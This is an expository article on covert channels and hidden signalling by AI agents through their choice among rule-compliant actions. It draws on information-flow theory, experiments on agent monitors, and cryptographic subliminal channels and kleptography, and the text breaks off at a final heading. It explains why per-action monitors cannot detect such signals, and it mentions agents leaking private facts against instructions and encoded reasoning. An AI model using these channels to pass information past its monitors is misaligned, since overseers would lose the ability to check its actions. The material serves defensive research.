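# Hidden signalling by AI agents through the choice among policy-compliant actions

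## What an agent can reveal by choosing among permitted actions

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or calling software tools, to carry out a task. Its operator sets rules for those actions, and an action that obeys every rule is policy-compliant. Most tasks allow several policy-compliant actions, and hidden signalling means passing information through the agent's choice among them. Computer scientists began to study this problem in ordinary programs in the 1970s and in cryptographic devices in the 1980s. Research on it in AI agents is much newer.

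### Eight valid schedules

A delivery company uses an agent to plan its rounds. Every evening the agent publishes the next day's schedule on the company's website, where drivers, clients and anyone else with access can read it. The agent has read the clients' files to plan the rounds, and one file contains the confidential fact that the client, a furniture maker, will close its northern warehouse in the spring. The company's rules require that every parcel arrive within its promised window, that no driver exceed the legal hours, and that the schedule mention nothing from the clients' files. Tonight exactly eight schedules, numbered 1 to 8, satisfy these rules. They differ only in things the company has no preference about, such as which of two neighbouring streets a van visits first.

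Suppose the agent publishes number 5. A checker tests it against each rule, and it passes. The other seven would have passed too. Anyone who reads number 5 finds a list of times and addresses that mentions no warehouse.

Whether the choice of number 5 had anything to do with the warehouse depends on what the agent would have published if the file had been different. Suppose there are two versions of the evening, with the same parcels and rules, but the client is closing the warehouse in one and keeping it in the other. If the agent would publish each of the eight schedules with the same probability in both versions, its choice reveals nothing about the warehouse. If the probabilities differ, someone who knows how they differ can learn about the warehouse from a schedule that is correct in every respect.

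*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to define a "behavioural side channel". Such a channel exists when the probabilities of the visible actions change with the secret while the task and the onlooker's prior knowledge stay the same. The definition doesn't require intent, so an agent with a habit left over from training can meet it as well as one trying to pass a message.

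### Sender, receiver, observer

The eight schedules form the valid set, which contains all the policy-compliant actions open to the agent at one decision. Each is also what mathematicians call a witness, a solution that proves a requirement is met. Publishing schedule 5 proves that a lawful round exists for tomorrow, as would publishing any of the other seven.

The agent is the sender if its choice depends on the confidential fact. The receiver is whoever draws the conclusion about the warehouse. The observer, called the warden in older literature, checks the agent's actions for hidden signals. The older name comes from a puzzle that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983, in which two prisoners must plan an escape while a warden watches. The receiver and the observer may look at exactly the same schedule, but the receiver has the advantage of knowing how to read it.

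That knowledge is a shared convention, which is common knowledge that lets a sender and a receiver give the same meaning to a choice. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat conventions as "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world determines them. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's signalling game, in which a sender sees some state of the world, a receiver has to act on it, and both want the action to fit the state. Many pairings of signals with states would work equally well, as long as both players use the same one. An observer can therefore have a complete list of the eight schedules and still not know what, if anything, number 5 stands for.

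Valid sets are common in ordinary work. In *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, Anderson mentions the mapmaker who draws a small map from a larger one and must decide, more or less arbitrarily, which bends of a coastline to keep. The paper also notes that a programmer has some freedom in the order in which a program saves and restores values in the processor, and that IBM used such orderings as "birthmarks" in litigation against firms that had copied its code. The orderings gave information about who had written the program, even though nobody had agreed in advance what they would mean.

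### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Measuring how much a choice reveals requires three ideas from information theory, which Shannon (1948) founded with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon set aside what messages mean and treated each one only as "one selected from a set of possible messages". That description also fits a published schedule.

Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, such as the toss of a fair coin. Each doubling of the number of equally likely options adds one bit, so a choice among four yields two bits and a choice among eight yields three. A roll of a fair six-sided die yields about 2.58 bits. If all eight schedules are equally likely, learning which one the agent published provides three bits, as much as learning the results of three coin tosses.

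Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an outcome before seeing it. It is zero when the outcome is certain, as with a two-headed coin. For a given number of outcomes, it is greatest when all are equally likely. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right.

Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose someone rolls a die under a cup and announces only whether the number is even or odd. The announcement cuts the possibilities from six to three and the listener's uncertainty from 2.58 bits to 1.58, so the mutual information between the roll and the announcement is exactly one bit. If the person instead announced the result of a coin toss, the listener would learn nothing about the die, and the mutual information would be zero. Shannon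 showed that learning one thing never raises the average uncertainty about another, and leaves it unchanged only when the two are independent.

The mutual information between the warehouse closure and the published schedule measures how much the delivery agent reveals about the closure. The schedule's entropy does not. An agent that chose one of the eight schedules at random every evening, without regard to the client's file, would produce the full three bits of entropy and reveal nothing about the warehouse, so varied behaviour alone is not evidence of a leak.

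A receiver who starts with even odds on the closure has one bit of uncertainty. If the schedule always reveals the answer, the mutual information is one bit, which is the whole secret. If the schedule always shifts the odds to nine to one, for or against, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the receiver has gained 0.53. These partial leaks are harder to notice than a fixed code, and they add up if the agent makes many such choices about the same fact.

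### Lampson's bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the same difficulty with a bill instead of a schedule. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants the program to pass the data to nobody else. The customer can deny it access to other files and programs, but the program's owner has to be paid and so must get a copy of the bill. If the program calculates the bill, the exact amount can depend on the data, and a customer who expects to pay about $40 will pay $40.12 as readily as $40.13.

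The bill was one of seven leaks on Lampson's list. Others ran through temporary files, or through the load that a program puts on a shared computer, which a second program can detect as a change in speed. Lampson also points out that leaks are harder to deal with than bad work, because a customer who gets a wrong answer has the answer as evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

(The vocabulary has shifted since. Lampson called the bill a "legitimate" channel, because it exists to carry information, and kept the word "covert" for things like system load that do not. In the broader sense now common in work on AI agents, a covert channel is any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. A bill is meant to carry a price. Carrying the customer's data makes it a covert channel in this sense.)

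Total isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical. One alternative is to remove the channel by letting the customer determine everything that goes into it, which Lampson calls masking. Companies do something similar with purchase orders. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer computes the price from them, and the vendor may reject the order. If a service's bill is computed this way, the service cannot influence the amount. For system load, masking means that the operating system must hold the program to a pattern the customer has specified, if necessary by slowing it down or making pointless disk reads. This can be inefficient. A more efficient alternative is to leave the channel in place and limit its capacity, the largest amount of information it can carry per use. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill reduces the bill's capacity to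 "a few bits or tens of bits".

For the delivery company, removal means that something other than the agent's judgement decides which of the eight schedules is published. Reduction means giving the agent fewer schedules to choose from or having it publish less often. Cutting the valid set from eight schedules to two still leaves one bit, which is enough to signal a yes-or-no fact such as the warehouse closure.

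Removal is not always possible, as *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) shows by changing one detail of the story. Suppose the billing routine sits inside an old proprietary program that the customer can neither inspect nor run, and the customer can judge only whether a bill looks roughly right. The customer then cannot use masking and can only put an upper limit on the leak, equal to the channel's capacity multiplied by the number of bills. The bills that look roughly right now form a valid set from which the service chooses.

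Some designers of agent systems have aimed from the start only to reduce covert channels. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, concedes that such channels "cannot be completely eliminated" and lists an agent's choice between several legitimate summaries, phrasings or orderings among those that remain. Its remedies include fixed templates and limits on how often an agent may send anything out. They are meant to make the channel too narrow to exploit easily and simple enough to monitor.

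### Why AI agents bring the problem back

An ordinary billing program computes one amount from a written formula. An AI agent has usually read far more private material than any single action requires, and no formula determines which acceptable action it takes.

Shahriar and colleagues measured this in agents that operate a web browser. They built test websites in pairs. On the first site, the agent saw a private fact about its user, such as an office held in a trade union. On the second, it had to complete a task, such as registering for an event, and could choose between options that each matched one possible fact and a neutral option that worked just as well. The user had told the agent not to pass personal details to any website. In 7,630 sessions with six models, the agents took the option that matched the private fact 61.1% of the time. They took the neutral option in 31.2% of sessions,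 compared with 87.2% when they had skipped the first site and had no private fact to reveal. A preference for particular options does not explain the gap, since agents picked a given option in only 1.2% of sessions when the private fact was a different one. Agents hardly ever revealed which bank the user had, but nearly always revealed some account settings and personal attributes.

These numbers are good evidence that what an agent has read shifts its choices even when no one asks for this, but they are weaker evidence about hidden codes. The websites were synthetic, and the options had the secret written on them, so the site's operator could read the log without a shared convention. Each matching click also went against the user's instruction, so a checker who knew the secret could have objected to that click alone. Someone looking at schedule number 5 would have no such grounds to object.

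The tasks people give to agents tend to have large valid sets. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing them, notes that many tasks have more than one correct solution and that agents regularly find valid approaches the test's designers did not anticipate. In one case, a model asked to book a flight found a loophole in the airline's policy, so it failed the test as written but got the user a better result. An operator in that position does not know every member of the valid set, let alone which one the agent should have picked.

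The same guide concludes that it is often better to grade what an agent produced than the path it took. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* likewise recommends outcome-based checks for complex tasks, because an agent may take an unexpected route that is entirely correct. This is sensible advice for judging how well an agent performs, and Anthropic adds that developers should also read the full transcripts. But an outcome-based check accepts all eight schedules by design, so it does not examine why the agent chose one over the others.

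Looking only at the final output also misses the messages that agents send one another along the way. *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies those messages. It calls it selection-channel leakage when each candidate message is acceptable but the choice between them depends on private information. In one example, a personnel agent handling an employee whose visa depends on the job can send a colleague either a bare receipt or a vaguely worded reason, neither of which mentions the visa.

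To measure how much the choice alone could reveal, Xu and colleagues built a selector that saw the private fact, ranked the available messages by how much each would leak, and picked the safest. An attacker who read the selected messages guessed the private fact correctly 22.5 percentage points more often than one who had only the public information. Most of that advantage remained when the messages' content was masked and they were all made the same length. The selector is a laboratory device, since no deployed system would have the answer key. It was designed to protect the private fact, but picking the safest message in each case made its choice depend on that fact.

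## Why checking each action cannot rule out a hidden signal

The delivery company's checker can detect whether tonight's schedule breaks a rule. The furniture maker also wants to know whether the plan to close the warehouse affected how the agent chose among the eight schedules. People may call an agent compliant in either sense, and an agent can meet one standard while failing the other. For example, the selector that Xu and colleagues built sent only acceptable messages but leaked private facts through its choice among them.

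### Changing only the secret

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave the requirement on how actions are chosen its standard form, called noninterference, for systems that many people share. Suppose officers and clerks use the same machine, and the clerks must learn nothing about the officers' work. The officers do not interfere with the clerks if, for every possible sequence of commands, every clerk sees exactly the same output when the officers' commands are deleted and the rest are run. In one of the paper's examples, the protected commands create, change or delete a certain file that did not exist at the start. If those commands do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone has done to it.

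Ryan points out in *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* that mathematicians define a function's independence from one of its variables in the same way. The function f(x, y) does not depend on y if changing y while holding x fixed never changes the function's value. For the delivery agent, y is the client's file, x is everything else that goes into the plan, and the value is whatever outsiders can see, which here is the published schedule. The schedule must therefore stay the same when only the file changes.

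Earlier security models listed who could read or write which files, so they could miss a leak that involved no forbidden reading or writing. In Ryan's example, a user tries to create a file and the system refuses because a secret file already has that name. The user learns that the secret file exists without reading anything secret. Under noninterference, this counts as a leak because the user sees a refusal that depends on the secret.

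The 1982 definition assumes a deterministic machine. AI agents usually have some randomness in them, so an agent may publish different schedules on two identical evenings. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for modelling agents, states the standard adaptation, probabilistic noninterference: if two inputs differ only in what the outsider must not learn, the outputs must have the same probability distribution. This is the test already applied to the two versions of the delivery company's evening, with one equation for each schedule k:

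P(k | closing, same task) = P(k | keeping, same task)

If all eight equations hold, the mutual information between the warehouse's fate and the schedule is zero for that task. This condition is hard for a real agent to meet. *PACE* (2026), a defence that screens an agent's tool calls, describes probabilistic noninterference as "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". A defender who screens tool calls sees only the calls and their results, and can't list every context in which the agent might make them.

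### The same schedule from two agents

The tables below give the probability that an agent publishes each of the eight schedules, depending on what the client's file contains.

An agent whose pick ignores the file:

| Client's plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the warehouse | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Keeping the warehouse | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

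An agent whose pick follows the file:

| Client's plan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the warehouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Keeping the warehouse | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the client is closing the warehouse and schedule 5 appears on the website, either agent could have published it, and it obeys the same rules in both cases. With the bottom row of each table hidden, even the agent that follows the file looks innocent, since it might just prefer schedules 5 to 8. The leak is the difference between the rows, and only one row applies on any given evening.

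A long record of schedules may not help either. If closing and keeping are equally likely and each evening concerns a different client, both agents publish each schedule one evening in eight. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, construct a pair of senders with this property for a task in which one agent reports incidents to another. Both senders route every incident correctly and produce identical statistics, but the messages of only one of them depend on a private bit. A monitor that knows the correct route for every message still cannot tell them apart, because it has no trusted record of the private facts behind each message. (Statistical tests on many actions do better when the agent's overall pattern shifts.)

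In computer science, a trace is the record of one run of a system. Many security rules are trace properties, which means each run can be checked on its own. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a rule that a program may not write to the network after reading a file. A program obeys this rule exactly when each of its runs does. Checking noninterference requires comparing runs, because whether it is acceptable to publish schedule 5 when the warehouse is closing depends on what the agent would publish if the warehouse were staying open.

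A requirement of this kind applies to the whole set of runs that a system can produce, and Clarkson and Schneider call it a hyperproperty. Formally, a trace property is a set of runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, one set for each system that meets the requirement. An example unrelated to secrecy is a service contract that requires a mean response time of under one second across all runs. No single slow run violates this requirement, because faster runs can bring the mean down. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a trace property, but they don't claim this is true of all such policies, because "information-flow policy" has no agreed definition.

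They also show why a careful rulebook doesn't solve the problem, using a system whose specification lets it output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so the set of possible outputs reveals nothing about it. But a programmer can build a version that always outputs the secret bit, which leaks the secret while doing only what the specification permits. Programmers normally assume that removing options from a correct design leaves it correct. That holds for trace properties but fails for many hyperproperties, including the secrecy of this bit.

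The company's rulebook resembles that specification. It permits the same eight schedules whatever the file contains, so the rulebook leaks nothing, but the agent must still choose among them and can leak information through its choice. Observational determinism is a stricter requirement that avoids this problem. Any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start must continue to look alike, and removing options can never break this property. But it also forbids an agent that ignores the file from picking a schedule at random, which is harmless.

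### What a check on single runs can catch

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to the guards that operators place around AI agents, which typically inspect each action and allow or block it. In the paper's main example, a scheduling assistant may reveal which slots in its user's calendar are free, but the reason a slot is busy must not affect what it offers. The assistant offers slot 10 when a particular busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when it holds a confidential interview. Slots 10 and 11 are free in both cases, so neither offer is wrong.

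The paper proves that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch no violation of this kind. For example, a run might end with an offer of slot 11. An innocent assistant that offers slot 11 regardless of the reason would produce exactly the same run, so the monitor cannot flag this run without risking a false alarm. The same reasoning applies to every other run, so the monitor never flags anything. Such a monitor can catch violations only if some false alarms are accepted. It could block everything an agent sends after opening a private file, but then the delivery agent would never publish a schedule.

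Making the monitor more intelligent doesn't change the result. Pandey, Jain and colleagues asked nine language models to judge the assistant's actions one by one, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight models blocked none of these actions. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked an action in 3 of 30 cases with a leak and in 1 of 30 without. All nine stopped an openly forbidden action every time, so the judges were not simply lax. When the same models saw both versions of the run side by side, eight spotted the violation in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick spotted it in 17. Every one of those pairs contained a leak, so the counts don't show how often the judges would have accused an innocent agent.

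None of the six published guard designs in the paper's survey compares runs, though the survey relied on descriptions of the designs and did not test them. Besides comparing runs or tolerating false alarms, an operator can try to prevent hidden signals by having the agent produce its output from the permitted information alone. This removes the output's dependence on private information, but it requires an extra run and loses whatever the private information would have contributed.

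If a deterministic agent acts differently in two runs that differ only in the secret, those runs prove a leak. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses such pairs as tests. In one example, an agent that has read an account number also reads an email containing malicious instructions. When the account number changes and the email stays the same, the agent makes a different request that an outsider can see. The delivery company could run its agent twice with the same parcels and change only the client's file. But if the agent has any randomness, two different schedules don't prove a leak, because an agent that ignores the file would often produce them too. The company then has to estimate probabilities from many runs, and can never be certain whether the agent leaks.

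Testing for a hidden signal also requires deciding what counts as visible. Pandey, Jain and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a scheduling assistant in 80 episodes, and their analysis first found a significant hidden signal. When they read the raw outputs, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots whatever the hidden reason, and that the software had picked up a difference in wording. They discarded the finding because their policy concerned the slots. That was reasonable for their policy, but a colleague who receives the message also sees its wording. If the wording varies with the hidden reason, that variation is a leak by Goguen and Meseguer's definition.

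### Private facts the agent is supposed to use

A medical agent has to use private facts to refer patients to the right specialists. Under plain noninterference, every useful referral would be a leak. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, survey ways to change the definition to allow permitted disclosures. Many ordinary systems need such disclosures. A statistics office may publish the average of secret salaries, and a login page that rejects a wrong password reveals that the guess was wrong.

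One approach sorts the possible secrets into groups and requires a program to produce the same visible result for any two secrets in the same group. If the program may reveal only whether a secret number is odd or even, then 4 and 10 must produce the same result, but 4 and 7 need not. Noninterference is the special case in which all secrets belong to one group. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks and prompt injection in agents, similarly includes an allowed leakage in its definition of security.

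For the medical agent, the groups could be based on the specialty each patient needs. Suppose two patients both need a cardiologist, and one also has a history of depression that has no bearing on the referral. If three cardiologists are equally suitable, both patients must have the same chance of being referred to each one, regardless of the depression. The letter openly reveals that the patient has a heart problem, as it should, but the agent could leak other information through its choice among the three cardiologists.

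A policy that permits revealing part of a secret can also let an attacker learn all of it. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a policy that lets a shop record up to four digits of a credit card number with each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. They therefore consider who releases the information, where, and when, as well as what is released. They also propose the principle that a permitted release must never hide another leak.

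Someone still has to decide which influences are permitted, and Pandey, Jain and colleagues concede that this can take substantial human judgement. A poor decision changes what counts as a violation, but their theorem about single runs holds however the influences are classified.

### Correlations and habits

Suppose clients who are about to close a warehouse tend to send fewer parcels. Schedules will then correlate with closures even if the agent never opens a client's file. A competitor could learn something about closures from the schedules, but the information would come from the number of parcels, not from the agent's choice. The noninterference test correctly detects no hidden signal here, because it changes only the file while holding the parcels fixed, and the agent's choice stays the same.

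McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* gives the example of a system that copies each new public entry into a secret log before the entry appears, so that nobody can escape the audit. The log therefore always predicts the public entry, although it has no influence on it. McLean concludes that a breach requires causal as well as statistical dependence.

Conversely, a secret can change what everyone sees without everyone being able to learn it. In Ryan's example of encryption, changing the secret text changes the visible coded text, but if the encryption is strong, a reader needs the key to learn anything about the secret text, and with the key can read all of it. Any test for hidden signals therefore has to treat a receiver's key as part of what that receiver sees.

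Whether an agent's habit is harmless depends on which fact needs protection. Always publishing the lowest-numbered schedule, for example, passes the test for the warehouse, because the agent would do the same whatever the file contained. But the habit might still reveal which model the company uses, much as the order of certain instructions once helped IBM identify its code.

The difficult case is a habit that depends on the client's file by accident. For example, the word "northern" in the file might make the agent slightly more likely to start its rounds in the north, though nobody planned this or has noticed it. The agent fails the noninterference test, but whether it is signalling is less clear.

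### Intent, receivers and dependence

One reason to count any such dependence is that the client loses the same secret whether or not the agent intends to reveal it. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to report incidents without disclosing certain administrative details. Without any attack, 18.8% of its messages stated at least one of those details, compared with 61.1% when the instructions asked for them, so the prohibition reduced the leak but did not end it. The records were synthetic and the disclosures were open rather than hidden, but the results show that an agent's messages can depend on a private fact against its instructions and without any plan to pass it on. A company can also test for dependence by changing the file and running the agent again.

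The objection is that "signalling" normally implies a receiver. In Lewis's game a signal has a meaning only because sender and receiver use the same pairing, and nobody uses the accidental pairing between "northern" and the northern streets. Some researchers build the receiver into their definition of steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside ordinary ones. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues describe one such approach, which compares how much a receiver who can decode a message gains from it with how much a reader who can't decode it gains. This usefully excludes dependences that are useless to everyone. But a receiver can appear later. The company's schedules may stay online for years, and a competitor who eventually learns which warehouses closed could work out the agent's habit from old schedules and apply it to new ones.

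Intent matters for other reasons. People judge a deliberate betrayal more harshly than a quirk, and they should expect different behaviour afterwards. If the company fixes the order of the streets, an accidental habit of starting in the north disappears, but an agent that is trying to pass the fact on has a reason to look for another way to do so. Intent is a poor test for a leak, though, because it may leave no trace in the actions. Pandey, Jain and colleagues note that their assistant's switch from slot 10 to slot 11 could be a benign tie-break, a hostile choice or the result of an injected instruction, and a guard that checks each action cannot distinguish between these.

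Dependence is therefore the better test of whether an agent leaks. Whether a receiver exists affects how much harm the leak does now, and intent affects whether closing one channel is likely to be enough.

### Similar phenomena

In open signalling, an agent states the secret or marks it in a way anyone can read. A rule against disclosing the secret forbids this, and checking that action alone can catch it.

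A timing channel carries information through the timing or duration of an agent's actions. Ryan notes that the original definition of noninterference does not include time, but McLean covers timing channels with a similar definition that includes the resource use outsiders can detect.

Encoded reasoning occurs when the steps a model writes before answering have a meaning that a human reader would miss. The intended reader may be the same model a moment later, so encoded reasoning doesn't require a second party.

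In subliminal learning, a model acquires traits from training data that another model produced, even though the data has no visible connection to those traits. No one has to decode information from the data for this to happen.

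## Hidden channels in signatures and backdoors in cryptographic devices

Since the late 1970s, cryptographers have studied deliberate hidden signals in machines that sign and encrypt messages. A specification defines exactly which outputs of these machines are valid, so cryptographers can count them and prove how much information a choice among them can hide. Some of their results apply to AI agents, but others depend on conditions that agents may not meet.

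### The prisoners and the missile silos

In the prisoners' problem, which Simmons posed in 1983, two prisoners can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden suspects an escape plan and will pass on only messages whose content is completely open. The warden lets them write because one of them might fall for a forged or altered message. The prisoners expect forgeries, so they insist on being able to check that each message really came from the other. Every message therefore consists of readable text and extra data that proves who wrote it. The warden has to let that data through, and the prisoners can use it to plan their escape. Simmons called this a subliminal channel, a covert channel inside a valid cryptographic output.

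The idea came from arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) dates it to 1978, when the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos were full. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, describes the plan. Trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, so that a Soviet first strike would have to destroy all 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was there, sign this one-bit answer and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring station.

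The signature protected the Soviets by stopping the Americans from faking an answer. The Americans needed the signed report to reveal nothing beyond its text. Ten extra bits would have been enough to identify the silo a report came from, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A sensor that conveyed those bits through its choice among valid signatures would still have reported the missile correctly every time, and the monitoring station would have found nothing wrong.

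Klaus Schmeh's ScienceBlogs post *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) recounts that experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Simmons at Sandia, which was helping to design the hardware. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. Some details of the story are doubtful. Simmons wrote it down about 20 years later, using illustrations from old notes that even their author could no longer understand, and one of Schmeh's readers disputes that the treaty of the time required any cut in Minuteman missiles. The United States never used the scheme; according to Simmons, it cost too much. Anderson's chapter adds that a later missile treaty relied instead on spot checks, in which the Russians could name 20 silos and the Americans would uncover them for Russian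 satellites to see.

### Why one message can have many valid signatures

A digital signature is a number that the signer computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the secret key can feasibly produce it. In many schemes the signer also draws a fresh random number for each signature, which helps protect the secret key. Different random numbers give different signatures on the same message, and all of them pass the check. These signatures make up the signer's valid set, just as the eight lawful schedules make up the delivery agent's valid set.

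In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explains what sending a hidden message requires, starting with a simpler kind of authentication from the 1983 paper. Exchanging m bits of message with r bits of authentication takes at least m + r bits. The r extra bits contain something the receiver already expects. In one example, every genuine message is a 48-bit number followed by 16 zeros, and the sender encrypts the whole string. A forger without the key can only guess, and a random guess has a 1 in 2^16 (65,536) chance of decrypting to a string that ends in 16 zeros.

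Suppose the sender also wants to hide h bits, where h is less than r. Each readable message now needs 2^h acceptable encrypted forms instead of one. That makes a random guess 2^h times as likely to be acceptable, so the forger's chance rises from 1 in 2^r to 1 in 2^(r−h). Each hidden bit therefore costs one bit of authentication. With 16 bits to start from, the exchange looks like this:

| Hidden bits | Authentication left | Chance that a random forgery passes |
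|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 bits | 1 in 65,536 |
| 1 | 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 |
| 10 | 6 bits | 1 in 64 |
| 15 | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |

The receiver bears this loss of security. If the silo sensors had used 16 bits of authentication, Moscow could have learned where each missile was, but would have been much easier to fool about whether the missile was there.

The observer, whom Simmons calls the host, gains nothing from the change. The host decrypts each message and confirms that it contains exactly what it should. Simmons remarks that a host who concludes that nothing is hidden in the message is technically right, because the information lies in which acceptable form the sender used. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher.

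Signature schemes turned out to be worse for the host because they have spare bits. In the two schemes that Simmons examined, a signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. A message of L bits has about 2^L valid signatures, so 2^(2L) of the 2^(3L) possible strings are acceptable, and a random forgery passes once in 2^L attempts. The scheme thus uses L bits for the message and L bits for authentication. The remaining L bits can carry a hidden message as long as the visible one, without making forgery easier for outsiders.

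In both schemes, the receiver needed the signer's secret key to read the hidden message, and so could also forge the signer's signature. John Pollard broke one of the schemes in the week after Simmons presented the paper. The other, by Taher ElGamal, survived, and the US government later derived its Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA) from it.

Simmons asked whether any signature scheme had a wide hidden channel that did not require the signer to compromise the secret key. In *The Newton Channel* (1996), Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues answered that ElGamal's scheme did. Using the numbers the DSA standard then suggested, they calculated that an ElGamal signature could carry somewhat over 160 hidden bits. But they noted that the channel's width in bits equals the number of bits of the secret key that the signer is prepared to give away, so a more careful version of Simmons's conjecture might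 still be true.

Critics had suspected that the DSA's design maximised the room for hidden messages, which a senior NSA official denied at a conference in 1993. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the official was right, because the DSA lacks the extra channel they had found in ElGamal's scheme. Simmons had shown that it still has others. By 1998, he could report that the most popular signature schemes could potentially carry a couple of hundred hidden bits, compared with a couple of bits in the first examples.

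The size of the hidden channel depends on design details that a user has no reason to notice, because these schemes all do the same visible job. Some schemes allow only one valid signature per message, so the signer has no choice in which to hide information. Yvo Desmedt worked on schemes meant to be free of subliminal channels. Where the signer does have a choice, the hidden message may affect people who neither send nor receive it. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of a government that hides a citizen's HIV status or criminal record in the signature on a digital passport. The citizen can check that the signature is valid, but unknowingly presents the hidden record at every border.

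### Devices that leak only to their makers

Kleptography is the study of cryptographic devices that leak their owners' secrets in this way. Young and Yung introduced the subject in *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* (1996) by asking whether people should trust Capstone, a US government encryption chip, and developed it in *Kleptography* (1997). A black box is a device that people can use but not inspect. A kleptographic backdoor is a hidden change to such a device that leaks secrets, such as the owner's keys, to its maker through outputs that look normal. The sender and receiver are partners in the prisoners' problem, but here the device is the sender, its maker is the only reader, and the owner is unaware of the arrangement.

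If a maker put the same ordinary secret key into every device, anyone who opened one could copy the key and read every leak. Young and Yung avoided this with public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it. The device contains only the encryption key, and the maker keeps the decryption key. An engineer who opens the device may discover the backdoor, but can't read what it has already leaked.

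The owner also cannot rely on watching the device's output. Russell, Tang and colleagues (2015) note in *Cliptography* that crippling attacks are possible even when a device's output is indistinguishable from that of a secure reference implementation. The owner then has to inspect the device itself, which is difficult even for software whose code is public. Berndt and Liśkiewicz (2017) mention in *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* two notorious accidental flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library, that went unnoticed for more than two years even though nobody had tried to hide them.

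### Algorithm-substitution attacks

Some cryptographers thought kleptography far-fetched until Edward Snowden released internal NSA documents in 2013. Berndt and Liśkiewicz read the documents as showing that the agency looked for ways around strong encryption, for example by manipulating standards. They cite the controversy over the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. In *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014), Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway formally defined one kind of kleptographic attack. They stressed that they had no evidence that anyone was using it.

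In an algorithm-substitution attack, an attacker replaces an encryption program with one that takes the same inputs but also contains the attacker's own key. Bellare and colleagues studied these attacks on symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share one secret key. The attacker wants to recover the shared key or the messages from the encrypted text alone, without anyone noticing the substitution.

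They set two standards for going unnoticed. The basic one is that every encrypted message must still decrypt correctly, which is like the delivery company's check that a schedule obeys the rules. The stricter one is that no feasible test can distinguish the substitute's outputs from the original's, even if the tester knows the users' keys and lacks only the attacker's key.

Most symmetric schemes that use fresh random numbers fail both standards, because an attacker can substitute a program that leaks the user's key and passes even the stricter test. Bellare and colleagues call this the "danger of choice". A specification can require a program to pick a number at random, but an outside observer can't tell whether it did.

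Very little randomness is enough. For a scheme that draws r random bits per message, and in which each draw gives a different output, Bellare and colleagues put an upper limit on how much better than guessing a tester can do after q trials. As Berndt and Liśkiewicz report it, the limit is

q / 2^(2^r)

plus a term for the chance of breaking the attack's own cipher. Seven random bits give 128 possible outputs, and the first term becomes q/2^128, which is negligible for any number of trials that a tester could carry out.

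Bellare and colleagues also proved that schemes with only one valid output resist these attacks, but their proof assumes that the substitute never produces a message that fails to decrypt. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, showed that the results depend critically on this assumption, which looks harmless but severely limits what the attacker may do. The model also leaves out timing and assumes that the attacker has no other means of attack. Colombo and Vizár (2025) proved that no symmetric scheme can by itself withstand a substitution attack combined with key theft.

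### The link to steganography

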